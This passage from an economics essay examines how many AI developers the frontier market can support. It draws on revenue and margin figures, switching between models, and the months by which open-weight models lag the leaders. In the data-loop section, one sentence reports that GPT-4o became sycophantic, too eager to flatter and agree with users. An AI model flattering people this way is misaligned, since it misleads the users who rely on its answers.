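The difference arises because the formula assumes that customers see all models as identical. Amodei says that Claude, GPT and Gemini differ in style and are good at different kinds of coding. Customers who prefer one model for their work will pay somewhat more before they switch, so each developer can charge more than the Cournot price.

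Higher margins leave room for more firms. If each firm keeps a fixed share m of its revenue, it earns mS/n before paying F, and the market can support mS/F firms. In Amodei's example, with m at two thirds, S at $450 billion and F at $50 billion, that is six firms rather than three. Raising F to $60 billion leaves five. For the market to support only two, F would have to be between $100 billion and $150 billion, at least twice what he assumed. Six is an upper limit because new entrants would push margins down, as Amodei pointed out. His figure of three or four firms is within the range of three to six given by the two calculations.

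Price competition could also be tougher than in the Cournot model. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same thing undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving. No firm then recovers F, and eventually only one is left. They relied on observers who said that prices barely covered variable costs. But DonanımHaber's *OpenAI verimliliğini arttırdı* reports that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, was already 52 per cent at the end of 2024 and about 70 per cent by October 2025. Anthropic kept 12 per cent of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 per cent a year later, or 66 per cent after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

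These margins rose while several rivals stayed within six months of the leaders, which is strong evidence against the Bertrand description but weaker evidence that models are lastingly different. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could supply, and in a shortage even identical products sell for well above cost. Anthropic also warns in the filing that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Margins will be a clearer test of lasting differences between models once the leading developers have spare compute.

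### Trying the formula on real figures

The Cournot formula gives too few developers for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), and Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI alone had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. With these figures, S/F is about 1.3 and the formula gives room for one firm, but six developers were at the frontier on the last day of 2024.

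The difference arose because investors were funding development in expectation of later revenue. Amodei gave an example. A model costs $1 billion to train, and a year later it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, leaving a profit of $2 billion after training and serving costs. In that second year the developer also spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company as a whole loses money. The company keeps losing money, even though every model is profitable, as long as each model costs far more than the last.

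For the third quarter of 2026, the formula gives barely two firms. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion. If research took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as it did in the first half of the year, F was roughly $6.6 billion for the quarter, and the square root of S/F is 2.02. For the formula to give three firms, the other developers would have had to earn about $32 billion more that quarter. If we use Anthropic's actual margins instead of the Cournot ones, the same revenue supports two firms at a 66 per cent margin and three at an 85 per cent margin.

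These figures leave out what Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers earn from AI, which would raise the number, and researchers' salaries, which would lower it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts show a similar result. Together, the two companies spent about $38 billion to earn $27 billion. Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue, while OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue.

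If both kept growing by about 50 per cent a quarter and held their costs steady, one more quarter would cover that gap. They won't hold costs steady, but sales growth this fast still makes a quick shake-out unlikely. The formula should work better once growth slows. Amodei expects the growth in training costs to level off because compute is growing threefold a year, much faster than the world economy could grow even if AI raised its growth to the 10 or 20 per cent a year he thinks possible. By then firms will have to pay for research out of revenue, so the limit that costs place on the number of firms probably matters more for the 2030s than for 2027.

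### When research budgets grow with the market

The analysis so far has held the development cost F fixed while market revenue S changed. If F really were fixed, revenue growth would make room for more developers. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* makes the same point about natural monopolies in general, which are more likely in small markets and can end when demand rises. In the Cournot formula, a market four times as large supports twice as many firms, so with F at $50 billion, $1.8 trillion of revenue would support six.

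According to Korinek and Vipra, rising development costs quickly reduce the number of firms a market can support, while market growth increases it. In 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.7-fold, faster than the long-run trend of 3.1-fold a year for training costs. If both rates had applied across the industry, the number of firms it could support would have risen by about a fifth.

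The economist John Sutton explained in 1991 why some markets stay concentrated however large they become. He distinguished costs that technology sets, such as the smallest efficient factory, from endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose to raise because spending more on research or advertising wins customers. When a market with endogenous sunk costs grows, winning customers is worth more, so every firm spends more. Fixed costs rise with market size, and the extra revenue funds bigger budgets rather than new firms.

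If one of three equal firms improves its model until customers would pay 50 per cent more for it than for a rival's, its market share in Sutton's version of the Cournot model rises from a third to a half. Its earnings before F rise from S/9 to S/4, while each rival's fall to S/16. In Amodei's $450 billion market, the firm with the better model would earn $112.5 billion instead of $50 billion. Each rival would earn about $28 billion, which is too little to pay for a $50 billion research budget, so it would have to match the improvement or leave the market.

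The number of firms that remain depends on how much it costs to improve quality. Let β be the percentage by which F must rise to make the model 1 per cent more valuable to customers. In Sutton's simplest case, firms raise their spending until the number left, n, satisfies n + 1/n = 2 + β/2, whatever the size of the market, S. Two firms remain when β is between 1 and about 2.7, and three when it is between 2.7 and 4.5. A lower β leaves fewer firms because cheaper improvements lead every firm to spend more.

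Amodei argues that returns to training are logarithmic, which seems to weaken the theory. Each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to a model's performance, so each step costs ten times as much as the last. If customers valued each step equally, β would keep rising as budgets grew, and a larger market would eventually have room for more firms.

But customers may not value the steps equally. A model that can do a week of an engineer's work may be worth several times as much as one that can do an afternoon's, even if the two are one step apart on a test. If each step multiplies what customers will pay by the same factor, the logarithm cancels out. β is then constant, and Sutton's result holds exactly. The number of firms depends on the size of that factor:

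| Effect of ten times the research spending on what customers will pay | Firms that remain |
|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1.7 times as much | 4 |
| 1.7 to 2.4 times as much | 3 |
| 2.4 to 10 times as much | 2 |

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of this factor. It can't be estimated from revenue growth, because Anthropic's 14-fold increase also reflects new customers and new products. The factor probably varies between uses as well, since a slightly better model may be worth a great deal to a drug company and almost nothing to someone who wants help with an email. In the table, a small increase in the factor reduces the number of developers from three to two. There is room for three if ten times the spending doubles what customers will pay, but only two if it triples that amount.

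Amodei told Patel that moving from 50 to 70 per cent of compute on training would make a model only slightly better, so the extra $20 billion would be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel replied that even diminishing returns on a "genius" could be very high, and that a trillion dollars of compute would be worth having if a competitor was buying that much. Amodei agreed that there was some gain but thought the risk of bankruptcy outweighed it. A developer that commits to $1 trillion a year of compute and then earns $800 billion is ruined, and misjudging the date of a breakthrough by one year would be enough to cause such a shortfall. Fear of bankruptcy limits growth in spending more firmly than logarithmic returns do, at least for developers without another business to support them.

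Amodei's conclusion is close to Sutton's, though. He expects developers to spend a large and roughly stable fraction of their business on research, nearer to half than to 5 or 95 per cent. If research takes a fixed share of each firm's revenue, a Cournot firm can afford it only while its margin of 1/n, where n is the number of firms, is at least that share. Whatever its size, the market can then support at most three firms if the share is a third, and two if it is between a third and a half. Anthropic spent 36 per cent of its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2026, which would be too much for three Cournot firms but was well within Anthropic's actual margin.

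So far the data don't follow Sutton's pattern neatly. Anthropic's research spending fell from 103 to 36 per cent of revenue in a year when its market was growing very fast. But Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending in early 2026 reflects what it expected in 2025. Spending has since been catching up. Revenue per dollar of compute rose to $2.08 in the second quarter, then fell to about $1.70 in the third because compute spending grew by roughly three quarters while revenue grew by 47 per cent. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue.

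Sutton's theory also requires that firms can't recover what they spend. This is true of research, since nobody will buy a failed training run, but less true of chips, which a developer can use to serve customers or rent to others, as SpaceX does. A developer that falls behind can therefore recover some of its money by renting out its chips, which makes leaving the frontier less costly and might make investors more willing to fund an attempt to reach it.

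### Serving costs that grow with use

Natural monopoly is strongest where serving another customer costs almost nothing, as with most software. AI developers, however, have to pay for more chips as they gain customers. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the firm in Amodei's simplified example spends 33 cents.

Serving costs reduce the advantage of size. Amodei's firm spends $50 billion on training and $50 billion on serving. A rival with the same model and twice as many customers would spend $50 billion on training and $100 billion on serving, so its cost per customer would be 25 per cent lower. If serving were free, the rival's cost per customer would be 50 per cent lower.

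However, serving costs don't remove the natural monopoly in the technical sense. Three of Amodei's firms together spend $300 billion, while one firm serving all of their customers would need only one model and spend $200 billion. The single firm would lose this advantage only if buying so much compute raised the price it paid for serving by two thirds. Anthropic does say that it usually pays more per unit for the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds supply. But large buyers may also get better terms, and OpenAI's margins improved partly because it rented computing power at lower prices.

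Serving costs matter more for how quickly a leader could take over. A company whose product costs nothing to copy can take on a rival's customers almost at once, but an AI developer first needs enough chips to serve them. Anthropic had more demand in 2026 than it could serve, which left customers for its rivals even in the months when it had the best model. The shortage has helped several developers keep earning revenue, but will probably help less as the compute the leaders have ordered comes into use.

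## Do users and their data stay with the leader?

Once the compute shortage eases, the number of customers the leader keeps will depend more on how easily they can leave. Four things could keep them with the leader. In a direct network effect, a product becomes more useful to each customer as others join. In a data loop, customers' usage gives the developer data that improves the model. Switching costs are the money and time a customer spends moving to a competitor. Bundling means selling the model together with products customers already use.

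Goldstein and Salib note that even markets with strong network effects can stay competitive if customers can easily switch suppliers or use several at once (multi-homing), or if rivals can serve different groups of customers.

### Network effects

Goldstein and Salib point out that AI developers, unlike social networks, don't connect their users to one another, so an accountant gains nothing directly when another million people start using the same model. A larger user base may still have weaker, indirect benefits, because a popular model attracts more add-ons and more job applicants already know how to use it.

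OpenAI's recent history suggests that these effects are small. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), but this audience hasn't brought it more business customers. In a large sample of American firms, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI in October 2026, the same share as a year earlier, while the share paying Anthropic nearly tripled.

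### The data loop

Narechania's argument for natural monopoly includes a data loop. The first company in a market sees real customers' requests before any competitor does, trains on them, and attracts more customers with the better model. Goldstein and Salib think this loop is weak because each extra batch of user data helps less than the last, and too much can make a model worse. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree) in April 2025. They take this as a sign that training relied too heavily on what users liked.

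Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is, to a first approximation, irrelevant, mainly because of the shift to reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, developers improved models mostly by training them on more human-written text. Progress now depends more on reinforcement learning in practice environments that engineers build, and a developer with few users can build as many of these as a developer with a billion.

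They accept that user data could matter again. For example, a model learning an electrician's work might have to watch real jobs on video and tell a person what to do. But they doubt this would favour the company with the most customers, because the developer might have to pay the electrician, and well-designed rewards might be scarcer than data.

The capability rankings fit this argument. ChatGPT has a much larger audience than Claude, yet Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI in November 2026. If chat data were decisive, OpenAI should have been well ahead.

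A conversation with a chatbot rarely reveals whether the answer was right, but a coding agent, which carries out a programming task over many steps, leaves a record of the request, the changes it tried and whether the program then passed its tests. That record is close to what an engineer needs to build a practice environment, so user data and built environments are less distinct than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

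There are also many more of these records than a year ago. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that annual spending on the developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Google probably collects fewer records than Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent resends its history with every request, and developers cache the repeated part to save computing, so a low share of cached tokens suggests less use of agents. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American firms, found that the cached share of Google's usage is less than half that of its peers.

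Even if the records are valuable, the model developer often isn't the only company that holds them. Companies that build products on top of models see the same work, and some now train their own models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives two examples in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turned Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 into its own model, Composer. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi 2.6 further and raised its score on 100 legal tasks from 11 to 15 per cent, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's Opus. Differences of a few tasks in 100 could easily be chance, but the gap in cost, $84 with Harvey's model against $954 with Opus, is too large for that.

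Customers can also use their own records to compare suppliers' models, as Ramp does with a coding test built from its engineers' past work. This can make it easier for a customer to replace a model, even if the same records might help the developer improve it.

### Where business customers have gone

Ramp's payment data is the longest public record of businesses moving between developers. The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as a customer in any month it made a payment for the product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

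Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that about 4 per cent of firms paid Anthropic in January 2025 and 19.5 per cent did a year later. By March 2026 the share had risen to about 31 per cent. Google's share was 4.5 per cent in both January 2026 and that spring. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time.

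Ramp then changed its method to capture more payments by large companies, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains. The new figures are higher, so the old and new series can't be joined.

| Month | Method | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Original | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | Original | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | Original | about 31% | about 35% |
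| April 2026 | Original | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2025 | Revised | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| May 2026 | Revised | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July 2026 | Revised | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October 2026 | Revised | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The monthly changes Ramp published with the revised figures imply that Anthropic took the lead in May, not April. Either way, OpenAI went from far ahead to second place in well under two years, which is strong evidence that its early lead didn't lock in business customers. SpaceX is now gaining, and its share rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, to 6.3 per cent (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects a three-way race.

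The index counts a firm that pays $20 the same as one that pays $2 million. It misses people who use AI at work without an employer's subscription, as Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out. It also undercounts Google because many firms get Gemini as part of their office software.

Menlo Ventures instead estimates shares of spending. It puts Anthropic at 55 per cent of what businesses spent in 2026 on access to models through an API (the interface software uses to call a model), up from 40 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI rose from 27 to 31 per cent, and Google fell from 21 to 9. The report draws on a Morning Consult survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers in September, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. On these shares, the effective number of firms fell from about 3.5 to about 2.5 in a year, so this part of the market is becoming more concentrated,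 although its leader has changed.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an investor in OpenAI. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a16z surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and put OpenAI at about 56 per cent of spending. Each investor found that the company it had invested in had more than half the market. Neither necessarily cheated, since a16z surveyed only very large companies, before most of Anthropic's growth in 2026. Other payment data supports Menlo's ranking. Vercel, whose service passes developers' requests on to many different models, found that Anthropic received 65.1 per cent of the spending in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026).

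### Using several models at once

Many of Anthropic's new customers kept paying OpenAI. In January 2026, 16 per cent of firms in Ramp's sample paid both, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Kharazian (2026) gave two possible explanations in *Anthropic's breakout month*. Different teams may prefer different models, in which case the overlap should last, or firms may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one, in which case it should shrink.

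The share of firms paying both Anthropic and OpenAI has grown so far. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent paid both, or at least half of the firms that bought AI. The change of method explains some of the rise since January, but probably not most of it, because it raised the October 2025 shares by only 2.3 points for Anthropic and 4.8 for OpenAI.

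Larger companies spread their business across more AI providers. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 81 per cent of the companies in a16z's survey used three or more families of models. Okta (2026), which manages employees' logins, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June, and that the group using only one was shrinking.

Kharazian calculates that 1 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies, and Ramp found that the firms spending the most per employee use several suppliers. Most of the revenue therefore comes from customers with the skills to switch suppliers. Losing a few of them would reduce a leader's revenue far more than losing thousands of small firms.

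### Agents, memory and contracts

For most uses, switching models is easy. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), called the cost of moving between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, minimal. Software called a router can switch automatically, sending each request to the cheapest model that is good enough for it. Ramp (2026) says that customers of the router it launched in August cut their costs by 40 per cent on average. Ramp therefore has a commercial interest in easy switching, which may bias its economists' reports that lock-in is weak.

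Some customers do face costs when they switch models. According to eWeek, these costs have grown for the uses companies adopted first, such as customer support and searching internal documents. In an MIT Sloan interview about why firms don't move to cheaper open models, Nagle said that people "build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model". An estimate that such moves could save $25 billion a year leaves out the cost of rebuilding those systems.

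Agents could make it harder to switch providers. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised in its systems has to give it permissions, connect it to databases and check that it behaves safely, and would have to redo much of this for a replacement. Switching is still easy when an engineer directs the agent.

Most business use still seems to be of the second kind, according to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026). If agents worked around the clock, weekends would account for a growing share of usage. But Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. The test could miss some autonomous agents, such as those that answer customers' questions, because they would also be busiest when customers are at work.

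An agent's memory may also tie customers to a developer. A model keeps nothing between requests, so its "memory" is text that the agent's software stores and resends with each request. Customers may lose this text by leaving if the developer stores it, but if they keep it in their own database, they can give it to any model. *The Last AI Switching Cost* (2026), from the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a separate market forming for memory that customers keep themselves. It is too early to know which arrangement will prevail.

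Long contracts have had little effect so far. Based on what businesses have told him, Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that customers have the stronger bargaining position. Few commit to spending more than they normally would, and those that do get discounts. In the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from metered use, which customers can reduce at any time.

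Customers may be switching developers often because models are improving quickly. Tunguz argues in *The Bacon and the Skillet* that once the best and second-best models are nearly equal, customers will have little reason to switch, and switching costs will matter more than a small gain in quality. If so, customers' recent willingness to switch is a poor guide to the 2030s, because whichever developers are ahead when progress slows may keep their customers for a long time.

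### Bundling

The suppliers with the strongest hold on customers also sell other products. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) cites Google, which includes Gemini in its Workspace office software, and Microsoft, which builds its Copilot assistant into its own products. A company already paying for Workspace gets Gemini at no extra cost, so a separate chatbot has to be enough better to justify a second bill. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* reported that more companies were cancelling subscriptions such as ChatGPT after Google added Gemini to Workspace, and that some seemed to be moving to free options.

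Forrester's *Google Dethrones OpenAI As Agencies’ Preferred AI Partner* attributes marketing agencies' preference for Google to the way it connects its models to the tools they already use to measure audiences and place advertisements. A better model from Anthropic would lack those connections.

Bundling hasn't helped Google much with customers who build software on models. They choose a model directly, and Menlo estimates that Google's share of this market fell from 21 to 9 per cent. But bundling strengthens other Google businesses that could keep the company at the frontier, so it probably makes a two-developer frontier less likely.

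### How much do buyers pay for the best model?

Rising research budgets leave room for fewer developers if customers will pay much more for a better model. Anthropic's Fable 5 tested this in the summer of 2026, when it was the best model on the market and cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* concluded that the extra performance was "not worth the price tag". It found that after a month, Fable 5 accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. In July, businesses spent about three quarters as much on Fable 5 as on Sol, so at twice the price they bought well under half as many tokens.

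One month is a short trial, and customers may need longer to find work that justifies the price. Businesses also spend most of their money on models near the top. In October, 69.5 per cent of spending in Ramp's data went to Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the four most capable lines from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buyers seem willing to pay for a very good model, but often not for the best one.

Customers also pay much more for leading closed models than for open-weight ones. Menlo estimates that open models handle 19 per cent of American businesses' tokens but receive only 4 per cent of the spending. Average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones account for the difference almost exactly. In Vercel's data, customers paid on average 4.4 times as much for Anthropic's tokens as for everyone else's. This premium pays for frontier research, and a developer some months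 behind would struggle to charge it.

In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (April 2026), Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued that some buyers need the best model. In cybersecurity, for example, if attackers use a powerful model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank needs one at least as good to find them first. Neither side can risk falling behind, so both keep paying for the newest model. Smith expects the same in other fields where people compete directly, such as litigation, financial trading and fraud prevention, and thinks this could make Anthropic and OpenAI even more dominant.

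Most work isn't a contest of this kind. Kharazian writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that some companies have made cheaper models the default for all staff because they do the job well enough. The share of tokens going to the most capable models fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent. Customer service is also a good candidate for cheap, fast models. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department grew from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent between June and October. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much spending comes from the fields Smith has in mind, and some of it probably falls within the 72 per cent that engineering teams account for.

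In legal work, one of Smith's own examples, Harvey's adapted open model roughly matched Opus at about a tenth of the cost. But each model failed at least 85 of the 100 tasks. A law firm might pay almost any price for a model that could do half of them if its opponents were already using it.

Smith's buyers also have no reason to be loyal. A bank that must have the best model will switch suppliers whenever another developer takes the lead. Such customers would help concentrate most of the revenue among a few developers that take turns in the lead, but they wouldn't protect any one of them from a rival with a better model.

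## How quickly do other developers catch up?

Customers can pressure a leader only if other developers soon have models worth switching to. In 2026 the best Chinese and open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months on most broad tests. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

### The measured lags

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads open-weight models, runs them on public and private tests, and combines the results into one score, using a statistical method similar to the ECI's. It measures a model's lag as the time since an American model with a similar score came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, a score similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according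 to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models' cyber skills in two ways in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model from August, on the Cyber ECI, the cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

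| Follower | What the test covered | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | about 8 | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | just under 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
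| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI, average | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2 was six months behind on CAISI's tests but only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Tuning to public tests may explain part of the difference. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. The scores were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test built from real software bugs, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3, Opus 4.8 87.1 and GPT-5.5 81. PortBench also seems harder, which leaves the best models more room to pull ahead. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 and the American models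 all scored 95 per cent or more on three school maths contests, so those tests are almost useless for measuring the lag.

A lag looks shorter when measured in months than in points. The four-month average on the ECI corresponds to a gap of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year. The two figures differ partly because the frontier rises in jumps. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro raised the best score from about 150 to 153.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, which put it 5 months behind Gemini 3 Pro but more than 8 months behind GPT-5, the most recent leader it had passed.

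It isn't clear whether followers are gaining. Epoch AI's estimate of the average ECI lag of open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026. In cyber skills, however, UK AISI found that the lag fell from between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7. But the closed models that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched in UK AISI's tests date from February 2026 or earlier. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and it cautioned that open models might not repeat them.

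Test results conflict on how far behind GLM-5.3 is. Anthropic's researchers gave it 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It succeeded 50 times, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3 came out (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it would place the model at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The Cyber ECI combines several tests, so it is the better guide to overall cyber ability. For a bank worried about attacks on its browsers, the ExploitBench result may matter more.

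### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of building web pages. It also reported that Kimi K3 had placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking and cost 40 per cent less. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In Moonshot's published results on 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

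scaling01 objected to the choice of tests. Of the 35, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyber skills, long documents or hard mathematics. Epoch AI's first results had Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. Weak results like this one are partly why its lag was longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index.

If recent trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never overtake them on the ECI. Both forecasts extend trends of only a year or two.

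Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found a larger gap in cyber skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted the simulated network attack ten times and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times out of ten. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what customers could get them to do.

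At release, Kimi K3 was probably level with the leaders in some kinds of coding and four or five months behind overall. By mid-September, two months after its announcement, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Fable 5.1 at 164, while Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5. That put it about ten points behind, a gap the frontier usually takes nine months to cover. scaling01 had predicted something like this in July, arguing that the American companies were holding back stronger models.

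### Why less compute means a longer lag

Followers are behind partly because they have less compute. Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer has multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it, so a developer that doubles its chips and halves the computing needed for each result quadruples its effective compute. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its developer's effective compute, that everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and that the leader has R times as much as the follower.

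1. After t years, the follower has Gᵗ times the effective compute it has today.
2. It reaches the leader's present level when Gᵗ = R.
3. Taking logarithms gives t = log R / log G.

The leader has moved on by then, but since both grow at the same rate, the follower stays t years behind. These lags are illustrations, not estimates for any company:

| Leader's advantage (R) | Lag if G = 10 | Lag if G = 3 |
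|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 times | 5.7 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 25 months |

Recent trends imply a growth factor (G) of roughly 10. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Multiplying the efficiency gain by these growth rates gives a G of between 8 and 11, though some of the spending goes on serving customers and chips also get cheaper.

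The lag in months therefore depends on how fast the whole field is moving. With a G of 10, a developer can have less than a third of the leader's compute and stay within six months. If spending on compute stopped growing and only efficiency gains continued, a developer with half the leader's compute would be eight months behind. It would fall outside the six-month definition of the frontier even if its compute relative to the leader's had not changed. Amodei expects compute growth to level off, so this could matter a lot in the 2030s.

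The formula assumes a constant R. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI expected the compute gap between American and Chinese developers to grow in the near term, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls limited Chinese access to chips. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap in AI might be widening. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year and the follower's eightfold, R would rise by a quarter each year and the lag would lengthen. Using AI to speed up AI research could have the same effect.

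### Three routes for developers with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. With a G of 10, the formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of the compute will be a year behind, but the measured lags are mostly between four and eight months. Those lags correspond to an effective advantage of only two to five times, so the followers appear to get roughly two to five times as much out of each unit of compute as the leaders.

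Epoch AI looked at three ways other developers might catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If the leader has ten times as much compute and both become three times as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

A follower could take the lead only by inventing faster than the leaders. Scarce compute may push developers to try risky ideas that save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has developed several efficient methods. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ideas bring bigger gains at larger scale. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer (the design behind modern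 language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to invent faster.

Developers have sometimes copied a leader's advance within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also followed within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first full reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power that o1 needed, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess. Followers still have to pay for research. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Once a follower learns a new technique, it also needs months to train a model that uses it, and the leaders keep improving their own models in the meantime.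 Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their methods.

The evidence is strongest for distillation. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen models, which Alibaba had released as open weights. The scores below are from AIME, a maths competition; MATH, a broader set of maths problems; and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

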